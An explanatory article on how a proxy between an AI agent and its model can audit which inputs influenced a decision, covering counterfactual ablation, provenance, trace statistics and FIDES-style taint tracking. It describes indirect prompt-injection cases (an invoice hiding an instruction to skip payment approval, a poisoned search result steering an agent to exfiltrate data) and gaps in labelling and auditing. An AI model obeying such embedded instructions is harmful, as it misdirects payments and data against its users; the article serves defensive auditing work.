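# Which inputs influenced a model's decision: what a proxy can and cannot infer

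## What a proxy sees, and what it means for an input to influence a decision

An AI agent is a program that gives a task to a large language model and lets the model choose the actions that carry it out, such as searching the web, editing a file or sending a payment. The model only takes in text and produces text. Its *context* is all the text it gets for one call: instructions, the conversation so far, the results of earlier actions and its own earlier output. A *proxy* relays requests and responses between the agent and the model, or between the agent and its tools. Because every request passes through it, a proxy can store all the text that the agent sent before the model acted.

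If the agent paid the wrong account, an auditor with such a store would usually want to know which email, web page or instruction led to the payment. The store shows which inputs could have led to it, but identifying the ones that did requires knowing how the model would have behaved with different text in its context, in runs that never took place. Methods for working this out differ mainly in how much access to the model they need and how strong a claim they support.

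### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, which runs on the user's own computer. The agent first assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools, some facts about the local environment and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model answers with either a message for the user or a *tool call*, a structured request to run a named function with certain arguments. After a tool call, the agent runs the function, appends the output to the prompt and calls the model again. The cycle ends when the model answers with a message and no tool call, which may take hundreds of rounds. The model only requests actions, and other software carries them out, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* also explains for Claude. A proxy in the right place can therefore catch an action before it is carried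 out.

Two features of this traffic help a proxy. The calls are stateless, meaning that Codex sends the whole history each time instead of a pointer to a stored conversation. Anthropic's *API usage primer for Claude* describes the same arrangement. Also, as long as new material is only added to the end of a conversation, each prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so the provider can reuse earlier computation and a proxy can immediately identify what each round added. Users can also set where Codex sends its requests, so they can insert a proxy without changing the agent's code.

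The proxy's record is incomplete, though. OpenAI's server decides the order of the opening items in the prompt and supplies the content of the system message, so the proxy sees material that goes into the prompt but not the exact prompt. The model's reasoning comes back as a readable summary plus an encrypted block, which the agent returns with the next request. The proxy therefore relays material that may influence the next decision but that it cannot read. When a conversation gets too long, Codex has the server compact it into a shorter list of items, one of them encrypted. From then on, any influence an old document has on a new decision passes partly through content the proxy cannot read. Some tools also run on the provider's side. With Anthropic's own web search, one request can set off several searches before any response leaves the provider's servers. The response lists what ran and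 what came back, but normally too late for a proxy to intervene.

### Three kinds of proxy

The simplest kind is a *recording proxy*, which relays traffic and stores it. This provides *content provenance*, a record of which text entered a context, when and from where. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, calls the relation that such a record establishes "use". It defines use as the software around the model supplying an item to a step, which does not imply that the item had any influence.

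A *labelling proxy* also attaches labels such as "untrusted" or "confidential" to incoming text, works out labels for whatever the model produces from it, and blocks tool calls that break a policy. *APPA* (2026) describes such a system, which assumes the model might propose any tool call and keeps every policy check in code outside the model. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) builds the idea into a small programming language in which every value carries a label, and proves the language's security properties with a proof checker. These labels give an upper bound on influence. If every input is correctly labelled and none is "untrusted", then no untrusted input shaped the call, and no experiment is needed to show it. The bound is of little help when one untrusted newsletter sits among twenty trusted documents.

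A *re-querying proxy* can also send altered requests to the model. It can remove a document or replace it with neutral text, then check whether the model still makes the same call. This requires no access to the model's internals, and it is easy because the traffic is stateless, so each request is complete in itself. Of the three proxies, only this one produces evidence about what the model would have done with different inputs, but it requires extra requests to the model and adds delay.

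### An invented example

Suppose that a user asks an assistant to pay Harlow Paper the £7,200 due for March. By the time the model decides what to do, its context holds the request and four documents:

- D1, an invoice that came by email and gives an account number;
- D2, the company's own supplier record, which the company trusts and which gives the same number;
- D3, a policy note under which any payment above £5,000 must go through a tool that holds the money until a second person approves;
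- D4, a trade newsletter with no bearing on the matter.

The model emits one tool call, which specifies the approval tool, the supplier, the account number and the amount, but contains no reference to the policy note.

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a source can reach such a call. In an *explicit flow*, pieces of the source reappear in the output, copied or reworded. The account number is an example. A text search finds it in both D1 and D2, but can't determine which of them the model drew on. In an *implicit flow*, the source changes what the model does, but none of its content appears in the output. D3 works like this, so searching the call for traces of the note finds nothing. The paper illustrates implicit flow with a poisoned search result that makes an agent switch from its code-running tool to one that posts data to an outside server. The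 server's address does reappear in the call, so only the switch between tools is implicit.

### The counterfactual test

*Causal attribution* is a claim about how the output, or its probability, would change if a given input were different. Write C for the context, X for the part of it under suspicion and y for the output of interest. A language model assigns a probability to every possible output given a context, so the test compares

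P(y | C) with P(y | C without X).

If the two differ, X influences y in this context. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) uses similar notation but writes the user's prompt separately from the set of documents; here C includes both. *Ablation* means making the comparison by removing or neutralising X and measuring the change.

The claim "D3 influenced the payment" is incomplete until it specifies y, the aspect of the payment that D3 influenced. Removing D3 should have a large effect if y is "the call uses the approval tool", but none if y is "the call gives this account number". Wang and colleagues go further and separate whether a step happened at all from how its arguments were determined. In the example, the user's request explains why there was a payment, and the invoice or the record explains where the money went.

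"Without X" also needs a definition. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) groups deleting, replacing and neutralising an event together, but for the supplier record these test different things. If D2 is deleted, the model still has the invoice. Replacing D2 with a record that shows a different number creates a conflict, and the model may well stop and ask the user.

If the model has already written something based on X, deleting D1 leaves some of its content in the context. For example, the model may have written "the invoice gives this account number" in an earlier round, or an encrypted reasoning block may contain the same thought. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) distinguishes two effects in agent histories. Editing what the agent is shown, with everything else held in place, isolates the direct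 effect. Measuring the total effect requires going back to a point before the event. A re-querying proxy that edits only the last request measures the direct effect, which can be much smaller than the total effect.

Even a clean ablation can mislead when inputs work together. The policy note matters only because the payment exceeds £5,000. If the note were removed, or the amount were £700, the ordinary payment tool would do. The note and the amount are *joint causes*: the model needs both to choose the approval tool, so each seems responsible for the whole effect when tested alone. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes the same pattern in failures that occur only when two steps both go wrong. With one step held at its faulty value, the other looks fully responsible, so the two effects add up to about twice the real total. The paper's remedy is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory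 that averages what each step adds over all combinations of the other steps. On a synthetic process with two planted causes and one idle step, this method correctly gave the causes 0.44 and 0.45 and the idle step roughly zero, though a synthetic process is much easier to analyse than a language model.

*Overdetermination* is the opposite problem. D1 and D2 are each enough to give the model the account number. If either the invoice or the supplier record is removed, the model can still read the number in the other. So *leave-one-out* testing, which ablates one source at a time and keeps all the others, gives both documents an effect near zero on the account number, the same as the newsletter. The effect appears only when both are removed together. To be sure of catching such cases, one would have to test every subset of the sources, which is 16 contexts for four documents and over a million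 for twenty.

### Why one recorded run cannot settle the matter

Suppose one model picks the approval tool because of the policy note, while another picks it for every payment, with or without a note. Given the context above, both emit the same call, and the recording proxy stores the same text. Nothing in that text shows which model made the call, because every input was present in the only run. Telling the models apart would require observing a call made without D3.

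More recorded runs do not necessarily help. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined how harmful content reached agents in a published collection of attacks. Responses from outside services carried it in 84.9% of the successful attacks, but 84.6% of the labelled tasks were designed to deliver the attack that way, so the first figure does not by itself show where agents are weak. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data did not show a difference between service responses and local files in either direction.

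The output is also a sample, because language models usually pick each token (a word or piece of a word) at random according to the computed probabilities. The same context may produce a different call next time, so one run does not determine P(y | C), let alone the difference that the test requires. If the provider reveals token probabilities, a proxy can score the recorded output under both contexts. Otherwise it has to send each version several times. It should resend the unaltered version even at temperature 0, the setting that is supposed to remove randomness. Shah points out that hosted models still vary at that setting because of how servers batch requests and round numbers.

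Repeated calls can show that an input raised the probability of an output, which is weaker than showing that it caused the particular output on record. Suppose, for illustration, that the model chooses the approval tool in 60 of 100 runs with the policy note and in 50 of 100 without it. Suppose also that each run with the note is paired with a run that has the same random draws but no note. At least 10 of the 60 approvals must change when the note is removed, because only 50 runs without the note choose the approval tool. As many as 50 could change, if the 40 runs that didn't choose the approval tool with the note would all choose it without the note. For a run picked from the 60, the chance that the note made the difference is therefore between one in six and five in six, and further sampling does not narrow the range.

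Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, explain where the gap comes from. Many sampling mechanisms produce the same token probabilities but imply different things about what the model would have written had the input been different. In one example, a model writes that its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. If "blue" is changed to "purple" and the model continues as usual, it may ask for the reader's favourite colour instead. Finding out how the original answer would have gone requires reusing the original randomness, and the answer then continues with lavender. Their method models the sampler explicitly. For each candidate token t, it adds a random number U(t), drawn from a Gumbel distribution, to the logarithm of the token's probability, and picks the token with the highest sum. The altered run uses the same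 random numbers, so a token picked in the original run can lose to another only if its probability has fallen relative to that other token's. If a single token settles the choice between the two payment tools, this rule gives the figure of one in six, because removing the note can only move runs away from the approval tool. A different sampler with the same probabilities could give five in six.

Chatzi and colleagues ran open models and controlled the sampler. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) infer random numbers compatible with a finished text, but this still depends on the model's probabilities. A proxy in front of a hosted model normally has neither the random numbers nor the full set of probabilities, so it can only make claims about probabilities. This limit matters little in the clearest cases. If removing the note D3 changes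 the approval tool from almost certain to be called to almost never called, the two bounds meet, and one can say with little risk that the note caused this call.

Everything so far concerns a single decision, where the context contains nearly all the relevant state. Following the consequences over several rounds is harder, because the tools have to run again and the world may have changed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested whether copies restored from identical snapshots of a simulated environment, with no model involved, continued in the same way as the live run. The copies differed from the live run in 9 of 24 cases at a simulated tool-failure rate of 5%, and in 20 of 24 at 20%, although they always agreed with one another. The snapshot had left out the current position in a stream of random numbers, and restoring it removed every discrepancy. Real payments are harder to replay than simulations,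 because they can't be repeated just for comparison.

### Influence and legitimacy

An invoice is supposed to influence a payment. If the company lets its assistant take account numbers from invoices, D1 may rightly supply the account number, and a large measured effect of D1 is not a concern. But if the invoice also contains an instruction in white type to skip the approval tool, and the assistant complies, that is *indirect prompt injection*, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in external content it reads. Garby and colleagues describe prompt injection as data "meant only to be read" that the model obeys as an instruction. The counterfactual test is positive for both the ordinary invoice and the doctored one, so telling them apart requires a policy about which sources may decide which things.

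Wang and colleagues use a separate relation, "support", for whether a source's content justifies a claim or an action. A third person can judge support by reading the two texts, whether or not the model used the source. In one of their cases, a tool's output changes a decision without justifying it, so the right annotation is dependence without support. The payment can have support without dependence, because D2 supports the account number even if the model took the number from the email. Someone worried only about a forged account number can compare the call with the supplier record, which takes less work than any causal test and answers the question better. That comparison can't show whether a hidden instruction displaced the policy note in the choice of tool.

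### The same distinction in databases

Database researchers had to separate origin from influence long before language models. Cheney (2010), in *Causality and the Semantics of Provenance*, lists several kinds of record they developed, including where-provenance, which tracks the sources of copied data, and why-provenance, which tracks the rows that justify a result. Cheney shows that a provenance graph can reproduce a run's result by storing it as a constant, with no link to any input. Cheney ranks such graphs by the other inputs for which they would still predict the right result. A proxy's log ranks low because it reproduces the recorded payment but does not predict the result of the same request without D3.

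*The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers* (Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues, 2010) moves from the origin of an answer to its cause. In its example, a user queries a film database for the genres of films by directors named Burton. The results unexpectedly include Music and Musical, and 137 rows are involved in producing those two genres, too many to serve as an explanation. The paper therefore ranks rows by responsibility, adapting definitions by Halpern, Pearl and Chockler. A row is a *counterfactual cause* of an answer if removing the row removes the answer. It is an *actual cause* if it becomes a counterfactual cause once some set of other rows, called a contingency, has been removed. Its responsibility is 1 / (1 + k), where k is the size of the smallest such set.

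The second definition addresses a problem that philosophers illustrate with two marksmen who hit the same target at the same moment. If a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, neither marksman is a cause. In the account number example, if we treat the model as deterministic, D1 becomes decisive once D2 is removed. Meliou and colleagues' definition therefore counts D1 as an actual cause with responsibility 1/2, and the same holds for D2. No contingency makes the newsletter decisive, so its responsibility is zero. This definition distinguishes the invoice from the newsletter, whereas leave-one-out testing does not.

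*Why so? or Why no?* (2009) observes that the database rows from which a positive query result is derived, its provenance, are in many cases also causes of it. A query is a known formula that gives the same answer every time, so software can work out the causes from the formula and the data. Meliou and colleagues prove that it can do so efficiently for a common class of queries. A proxy has no such formula for the model, so it has to test each counterfactual by sending the model another request, and each response is one sample of what the model might return.

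## Counting new material: recorded sessions of coding agents

To test whether an input mattered, researchers first need a list of the inputs and when each one arrived. An easy way to start is to count how much text each call to the model adds to the previous call. The SyFI lab at the University of Washington has done this for coding agents in its SyFI Trace Atlas, which covers 357,161 steps from Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A step is one call to the model and any tool calls the model makes in response.

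*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) uses the session logs that both agents save by default. The lab collected 4,265 sessions from 43 developers between September 2025 and June 2026. Before publication, it deleted the text of messages, tool inputs and tool outputs, but kept token counts, times and tool names. The data therefore show how much material entered each context, but not its content. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the data also reflect one group's projects and habits. A later edition on the project's site, SyFI TraceLab, runs to July 2026 and has 665,453 steps.

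### Prefix, append and adjusted append

These data divide the input of each step into two parts. The *prefix* is the opening stretch of the prompt that the provider has already processed in an earlier call and can reuse from a cache. The *append* is the rest, which the provider has to process now. Providers return both figures with each response, so a proxy can log them without reading any text. SyFI TraceLab publishes these quantiles for the 357,161 steps, in tokens per step:

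| | 25th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix, Claude | 59,949 | 126,180 | 467,082 | 918,111 |
| Prefix, Codex | 67,456 | 115,584 | 201,600 | 231,040 |
| Append, Claude | 384 | 857 | 5,342 | 232,206 |
| Append, Codex | 406 | 886 | 8,310 | 121,009 |
| Output, Claude | 132 | 252 | 1,671 | 6,571 |
| Output, Codex | 70 | 184 | 939 | 3,508 |

A typical step thus adds fewer than 900 tokens to a context of more than 100,000. Some of those 900 are not new to the conversation either, because the append often includes what the model itself wrote in the previous step. The Atlas corrects for this by comparing each step with the one immediately before it in the same session:

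adjusted append = max(0, newly appended tokens − previous step's output tokens)

Suppose one step has 40,000 input tokens and the model writes 450 tokens, including a command to search an inbox. The next step has a prefix of 40,000 tokens and an append of 1,200. Those 1,200 tokens contain the 450 that the model wrote, the search results and a little formatting. The adjusted append is 1,200 − 450 = 750 tokens, which is an estimate of how much came from outside the model.

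### Why the subtraction depends on the model

By default, the Atlas subtracts the previous output only for Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Its stated reason is that these models carry their whole output, including reasoning, into the next append, whereas GPT-5.4 and earlier Codex models omit the reasoning. If 300 of the 450 output tokens were reasoning that the next prompt omits, the append would be 900 tokens, of which 750 would be new. Subtracting 450 would leave 450, which is 300 too few. The Atlas leaves such steps uncorrected and so counts 900, which is 150 too many.

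Another page of the project's site offers a different explanation, based on caching. A provider can cache the computation it did while the model was writing, which puts the output in the next step's prefix instead of the append. SyFI TraceLab tests this on steps that follow an output of at least 2,000 tokens, by checking whether the prefix or the append grew by about the size of that output. For Claude and GPT-5.5, the output was in the append in about 98 to 99% of cases. For GPT-5.4, it was in the prefix in about 82% of cases and in the append in about 13%. In the invented step, a GPT-5.4 prefix would be 40,450 tokens and the append 750, so the raw figure would already be correct.

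Both explanations support making no change for GPT-5.4, but they differ on what the model reads. A third page, on redundant processing, assumes that Codex models carry reasoning into later context. The caching test is the better evidence for GPT-5.4 because it measures where the tokens went. It also means that the append partly reflects how a provider manages storage, which is unrelated to influence.

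The subtraction sometimes gives a negative number, which the Atlas sets to zero and flags. For example, if the cached prefix already contains the 450 tokens of output and the tool returns only 200, the result is 200 − 450 = −250. Negative results can also occur for the models that get the correction, because the output count can include hidden tokens that never return to the context. A zero may therefore mean that nothing arrived or that the subtraction removed too much, and the Atlas describes the measure as an approximation.

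The Atlas gives the quantiles of the adjusted append in a summary file that accompanies its chart, not on the page. It describes the usual value in a companion chart as in the "low hundreds of tokens", with a long tail of steps in which the agent reads a large file or receives a large tool result. For Codex, however, that chart subtracts only the visible output, while the main measure also subtracts reasoning.

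Expired caches cause a larger error. Zhu and colleagues found that steps with poor reuse start to appear after about five minutes of inactivity, and that after an hour almost every step misses the cache. If the user in the example goes to lunch, the same 41,200 tokens may be recorded with a prefix of zero. The adjusted append is then 40,750 tokens, although only 750 are new. Such misses are common enough to dominate the totals. Only 19% of all appended tokens in the original data were new material, and SyFI TraceLab gives 16% for the larger edition. An auditor who treated a large append as a warning of suspicious input would mostly be investigating expired caches.

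The same researchers avoid this problem in a separate calculation by subtracting the previous output from the growth in total input. In the example, that is (41,200 − 40,000) − 450 = 750, whether or not the cache has expired. But growth is a net figure, so if the agent drops a 5,000-token document and adds another of the same length, growth is zero.

### Recording content

A token count can't distinguish an invoice from a newsletter of the same length. For that, a proxy needs a record of the text itself, and it can build one by comparing successive requests. The main tool is a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from a piece of text. Identical text always gives the same hash, and with a good hash function different texts practically never do. The procedure is as follows:

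1. Split each request into its messages: instructions, tool definitions, user messages, earlier model output and tool results. Split long messages further, so that each email or file is a block of its own.
2. Hash each block, leaving out details such as cache markers that can change while the text stays the same.
3. Compare the list of hashes with the list from the previous request in the same session. Normally the old list reappears intact at the start, and everything after it is new. If it does not, align the two lists to find which blocks have disappeared, moved or been inserted.
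4. Label each new block with the time and its source. A block that matches the model's last response came from the model. For a tool result, the source is the tool call that requested it, including the arguments, such as a file name or search query.
5. Whenever the model makes a tool call, store the call with the hashes of every block in the request that led to it.

The proxy keeps one copy of each block's text, so it doesn't store a 100,000-token history again at every step. Published recordings of coding sessions already use part of this scheme. The files in NVIDIA's *Replaying Agentic Coding Sessions with Weka Traces* list each request's block hashes and record its timing and the nesting of subagents, which are helper agents the main agent starts for part of a task.

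Those hashes are for replaying cache behaviour, and a cache needs a stricter test of whether two blocks are the same than an audit does. *The Storage View Of KV Cache* (Chen, Waddington and colleagues, 2026) explains that a provider can reuse a cached block only when the same tokens follow the same prefix. Under that rule, changing one line of the opening instructions makes every later block count as new. An audit works better if it hashes each block by itself and stores the block's position separately. Two copies of the same text then share a hash, so the record must list each occurrence with its own source. Otherwise an account notice that arrived both by email and from the company's files would appear to have only one origin.

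The source labels have limits too. An inbox search may return the invoice and the newsletter as a single tool result, and if the proxy doesn't split it, both documents share one label. The label also shows how the text arrived, not who wrote it, so a forged invoice and a real one are both labeled "inbox search".

### What breaks the record

The comparison works best when a conversation only grows. Compaction breaks that pattern, whether it leaves an encrypted item, as in Codex, or a readable summary. Zhu and colleagues identified compactions as drops of at least 64,000 tokens near the session's peak that did not quickly recover. They found at least one in 4.5% of Claude sessions and 18.4% of Codex sessions. Of all compactions, 86.5% came in the middle of the agent's work, with no new message from the user. Smaller cuts are more common in Codex, where the context shrank at 31% of the steps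 that began with a user message.

What the proxy loses depends on who does the compacting. According to OpenAI documentation that a user quotes in the developer forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, compaction keeps all user messages word for word but replaces the model's messages, tool calls, tool results and reasoning with a single encrypted item. In the payment example, the proxy could still read the request to pay Harlow Paper, but it could no longer read the policy note if the agent had fetched it with a tool.

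Edits can also happen after the proxy has recorded the request. LiteLLM's *Claude Code*, part of the manual for a gateway that relays requests to many providers, describes an edit that clears old tool results once the input passes a threshold, by default 100,000 tokens. The edit keeps the three most recent results and replaces the others with a placeholder. For some providers the gateway makes this edit itself, so a recorder placed after the gateway stores what the provider receives. For Claude on Anthropic's own service, the gateway passes the instruction along and Anthropic makes the edit, so the recorded request still includes documents that the model did not receive. The response reports edits as totals, such as three cleared tool results and 8,240 cleared tokens, so the proxy has to infer which documents were cleared.

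A readable summary is easier to handle. It is a new block whose immediate source is the model that wrote it, but it may paraphrase any of the blocks it replaced, so the cautious choice is to link it to all of them. This makes the list of possible influences longer but keeps the policy note on it.

Some providers store the conversation history themselves. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes a Conversations API that can manage the state for an application, so that the application does not have to resend all the earlier input with every turn. The proxy must then rebuild the context from traffic it has already seen, and it will miss any turns that did not pass through it. Ronacher (2025) argues in *LLM APIs are a Synchronization Problem* that such interfaces leave a copy of the state on each side, with very limited means of keeping the two in sync. He also points out that providers always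 add material that never appears in the visible messages, such as role markers and their own rendering of the tool definitions.

Hidden reasoning leaves a different kind of gap, because the logs of both agents store it only in encrypted form. In the original data, reasoning made up 36.8 million of Codex's 90.1 million output tokens, or about 41%. A proxy can still hash an encrypted block and record when the model produced it. But if the model reasons early on that payments above £5,000 need approval, and an edit later clears the policy note, the encrypted block may be the only way the note still influences the decision. Searches that run on the provider's servers can create the same problem. According to Ronacher, some providers return the results as an encrypted block that the agent must send back.

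Finally, the proxy has to group requests by session. LMCache's *context engineering reuse pattern under the hood of claude code* traces one Claude Code prompt that triggered several requests before the main work began, including warm-up calls for the tool list and two subagents. Requests like these share little history with the main conversation. Chen and colleagues recorded 50 tasks in Open Deep Research, a program in which a supervisor assigns work to several researchers at once. Each task took 39.5 model calls on average, but only 20% of the input was potentially reusable, because the calls were spread over many short histories. Matching requests by their shared beginnings would split one such task into many apparent sessions.

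Chen and colleagues recommend an explicit session identifier for cache storage, and an audit needs one for the same reason. If a subagent reads the policy note and reports only "use the approval tool", the main conversation contains that sentence but not the note. The note becomes a candidate only if the proxy connects the subagent's requests to the payment.

### Does the newest block cause the next action?

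A record of what each step added to the context is only weak evidence that the newest block caused the model's next action. The model acted differently after the block arrived, but by then its own last output had also entered the context, and it was at a later point in the task, where it might have acted differently whatever the new block contained.

The payment example shows how wrong the inference can be. Suppose the policy note D3 enters the context at 9 a.m. The assistant then pays three bills, all below £5,000, with the ordinary payment tool. At noon the user asks it to pay Harlow Paper £7,200. The assistant looks up the supplier record D2 and searches the inbox, which returns the invoice D1 and then the newsletter D4. It calls the approval tool next.

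The newest block is the newsletter, which has no bearing on the payment. The payment depended on both the user's request, where the £7,200 first appeared, and the policy note. A reviewer who looked only for the source of the amount would miss the note. The note had been in the context for three hours, but removing it would have changed none of the morning's payments because it had no effect until a request met its condition. A reviewer who tested the note at eleven would have correctly found that it hadn't affected any payments so far, but that result wouldn't have justified ruling it out for the next one.

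If we attributed each of a coding agent's decisions to the newest block in its input, we would nearly always attribute it to a tool result, because 88% of the model calls that Zhu and colleagues recorded followed one. Many of these results matter mainly because they arrive. An agent that saves a file and receives "file saved" may go on to the next item of a plan it made ten steps earlier, and a differently worded confirmation would lead to the same action. The cause of that action is more likely to be the plan, or whatever prompted it.

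Times do support one firm conclusion about order: a block that arrived after a tool call did not influence that call.

### A list of candidates

A record with none of the gaps described above shows which texts could have influenced a call through its context and which could not. For example, if a confidential salary file appears neither in the context of a payment call nor in any earlier context that fed into it through a summary or a subagent, the file did not influence the payment through context. The record does not rank the remaining texts by influence. Matching their wording against later outputs can narrow the list, as can the agent's own log, but both methods rely on further assumptions.

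The list also leaves out everything the model learned in training. An assistant with no policy note in its context might still choose the approval tool for a large payment, because its training data had many examples of such caution. It might also supply Harlow Paper's account number from a web page it saw in training. If the number in a payment matches nothing in the recorded context, the model may have remembered it, made it up or read it in material that the proxy missed, and the record alone isn't enough to tell which.

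## Automatic taint tracking: FIDES

*Taint tracking*, a computer security method that dates from the 1970s, automatically keeps lists of possible influences. It labels data at the source, and software then passes those labels on to whatever it computes from the data. Taint tracking is part of a wider field, *information-flow control*, which sets rules about where labelled data may go.

### Labels and the join rule

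Dorothy Denning published the standard model in 1976. Lecture slides from Purdue University summarise its three parts: a finite set of security classes, a relation that fixes which classes information may flow between, and an operator that gives the class of combined data. The classes form a *lattice*, an ordering in which any two classes have a single lowest class at or above both. That class is their *join*, written ⊔, and it labels any data derived from data in the two classes.

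The smallest useful lattice for integrity has two labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted, with U above T. So T ⊔ T = T but T ⊔ U = U, which means one untrusted input makes the result untrusted.

A label can also list the people who may read something, in which case the join is the intersection of the lists. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of an assistant that reads one email visible to Alex and Priya and another visible to Alex and Marco. Its reply gets the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the reply can't go to Marco without someone's approval. If a label instead lists who may have written something, the join is the union, because everyone on either list could have contributed.

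In an ordinary program, software can apply the join one operation at a time. TaintDroid, a modified version of Android, did this to track private data through phone apps. According to slides from the Systems and Internet Infrastructure Security Laboratory, it stored a tag beside each variable. After a = b + c, the tag of a combines the tags of b and c, while an unrelated variable d keeps its own. To reduce overhead, TaintDroid kept only one tag per array, so a single private item marks the entire array. It also missed flows through branches. When a program runs "if x = 1 then y := 1", y depends on x even though the program never copies x into y.

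### Why one newsletter taints everything

For tracking purposes, a model call resembles an array with one tag. The model reads its context as a single stream of tokens, and no line of code specifies which document contributed to which word of the output. The safe rule therefore gives the output the join of all the input labels:

label(output) = label(input 1) ⊔ label(input 2) ⊔ … ⊔ label(input n)

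This rule also covers implicit flows inside the call, so the payment call carries the label of the policy note D3 even though it contains none of the note's text.

The payment example shows this drawback. The user's request, the supplier record D2 and the policy note D3 are trusted. The invoice D1 and the newsletter D4 came by email from outside, so they are untrusted, and the payment call gets the label U. If the company allows payments only from trusted contexts, the software blocks this one. Deleting the invoice would still leave the call labelled U, because the newsletter is also untrusted. If labels listed possible writers instead, the call's label would name everyone who wrote any of the five texts, but the auditor already had that list of candidates.

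The problem also grows during a session, because the model's output goes back into the context with its new label and every later call inherits it. Once the newsletter has arrived, the assistant can't make any payment for the rest of the session, even an unrelated one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this *label creep* "label explosion" and points out that labels lose their purpose when every piece of data carries all of them. It suggests replacing all-or-nothing labels with ones that estimate how much information an output carries about each source. Siddiqui and colleagues instead rerun the model on fewer inputs to justify dropping labels.

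### How FIDES keeps untrusted text out of the context

A third option is to stop most untrusted text from reaching the model that makes the decisions. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), a team at Microsoft, took this approach in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, which introduces FIDES, short for Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System. Its central component is a *planner*, which manages the conversation with the main model and turns the model's answers into tool calls. It works as follows:

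1. Tools attach labels to their results, either one for the whole result or one for each field. The system and user messages normally start out trusted and public.
2. Before adding a result to the context, FIDES compares each field's label with the context's current label. If a field would raise the context's label, FIDES stores its content in a *variable* and shows the main model only the variable's name.
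3. The main model can use that name as an argument in a tool call. FIDES substitutes the content just before the call runs. A call therefore has one label for the decision to make it and a separate label for each argument.
4. If the task requires reading the hidden text, for instance to summarise it, the main model can send a question to an isolated second model that has no tools. The answer goes into a new variable, which carries the join of the labels of the context and the variables that the question used.
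5. If the main model has to know a variable's content to choose its next step, it can open the variable. The context then takes on the variable's label.
6. Before each tool call, a policy engine compares the labels with the rules for that tool and allows or blocks the call.

FIDES builds on Simon Willison's dual-LLM pattern, in which one model has tools but never reads untrusted text, and a second model without tools reads that text. FIDES hides only the fields that would raise the label, so the main model can still read trusted fields in the same result.

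In the payment example, the main model reads the request, the supplier record and the policy note as usual. The inbox search returns two variables, one for the invoice and one for the newsletter. The model selects the approval tool and copies the account number from the supplier record. The call and all its arguments carry the label T. The main model never saw the copy of the number in the invoice (D1), so the number in the call did not come from there, which a text search could not establish.

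Now suppose the company has no record for this supplier. The main model asks the isolated model to extract the account number from the invoice, then passes the variable containing it to the payment tool. The call still carries T, but the account number carries U. Untrusted text did not affect the choice of tool, but it may have determined where the money goes. A strict policy would require a trusted account number. In their tests, however, Costa and colleagues used a rule for sending money that checks only the label of the call, not the labels of its arguments. Under that rule, a forged invoice could send the payment to the wrong account.

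Some tasks require the main model to react to untrusted content. For these, FIDES can restrict the isolated model's answer to yes or no, or to a short list of options, and record that restriction in the label. A policy may then allow an important action to depend on an untrusted yes-or-no answer, because the answer carries at most one bit of information, too little to hold a hidden instruction. The possible damage still depends on how the main model uses the answer. For example, one bit is enough for an attacker to determine which of two payment tools it calls.

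### What explicit secrecy leaves out

The formal guarantee concerns confidentiality. Costa and colleagues show that their tracking can enforce *explicit secrecy*. To define it, take a sequence of steps that the agent carries out and write g for its combined effect on stored data. Let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of the data that may differ in their secrets. Explicit secrecy requires that

if d₁ and d₂ agree on all public data, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) agree on all public data.

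Once the steps are fixed, a change in a secret can't change anything public. But the definition keeps g the same for both versions, and a secret may also affect which steps the agent takes. Suppose an assistant reads a confidential list of suppliers that the company plans to drop, then sends Harlow Paper one of two public brochures, depending on whether the firm is on the list. A check on the attachment's label passes because anyone may read either brochure, but Harlow Paper can learn from the one it receives whether the company plans to drop it.

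A stronger property, *non-interference*, also rules out such leaks. Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive, because it would essentially ban every call with a publicly visible effect after the agent might have read a secret. Garby and colleagues object that explicit secrecy is weakest where data and control are interchangeable, because information can then leak efficiently through control. They also point out that the FIDES guarantee assumes a deterministic model, whereas their calculus offers a probabilistic guarantee.

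Untrusted data can also affect decisions through information that the labels don't cover. In one FIDES example run, a user wants to add Alice to the Slack channel with the fewest messages. FIDES hides the channel names and message contents, but the main model can see how many messages each channel returned. The model finds an empty channel and adds Alice there. Anyone able to post in that channel could have changed the decision, yet the context stayed trusted. Labelling each list of messages as untrusted would have hidden its length too, so the gap comes from the labelling in this example, not from the join rule.

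### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office workspace, travel booking, banking and Slack. It has 97 user tasks and 36 injection tasks, and each injection task has a goal the attacker wants the agent to achieve. They paired every user task with every injection task in the same environment. In the attack they chose, the attacker knows which tools the agent has and hides instructions in the data telling the agent to use them.

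AgentDojo has no labels, so the team marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. The labels therefore matched the attacks exactly. The results show how well the mechanism works with suitable labels, but not how well a company would label its own systems against attacks it hasn't seen.

With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With checks, none succeeded against either, although AgentDojo's scoring counted three successes against FIDES that the team rejected after inspecting the runs. Across agents, the rejected cases included calls that the policy had blocked, harmless actions that it allowed, and attacks that changed only the text of a reply, such as by making the assistant recommend a particular place to a traveller. Attacks of this last kind pass the counterfactual test for influence, but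 the policies cover only tool calls.

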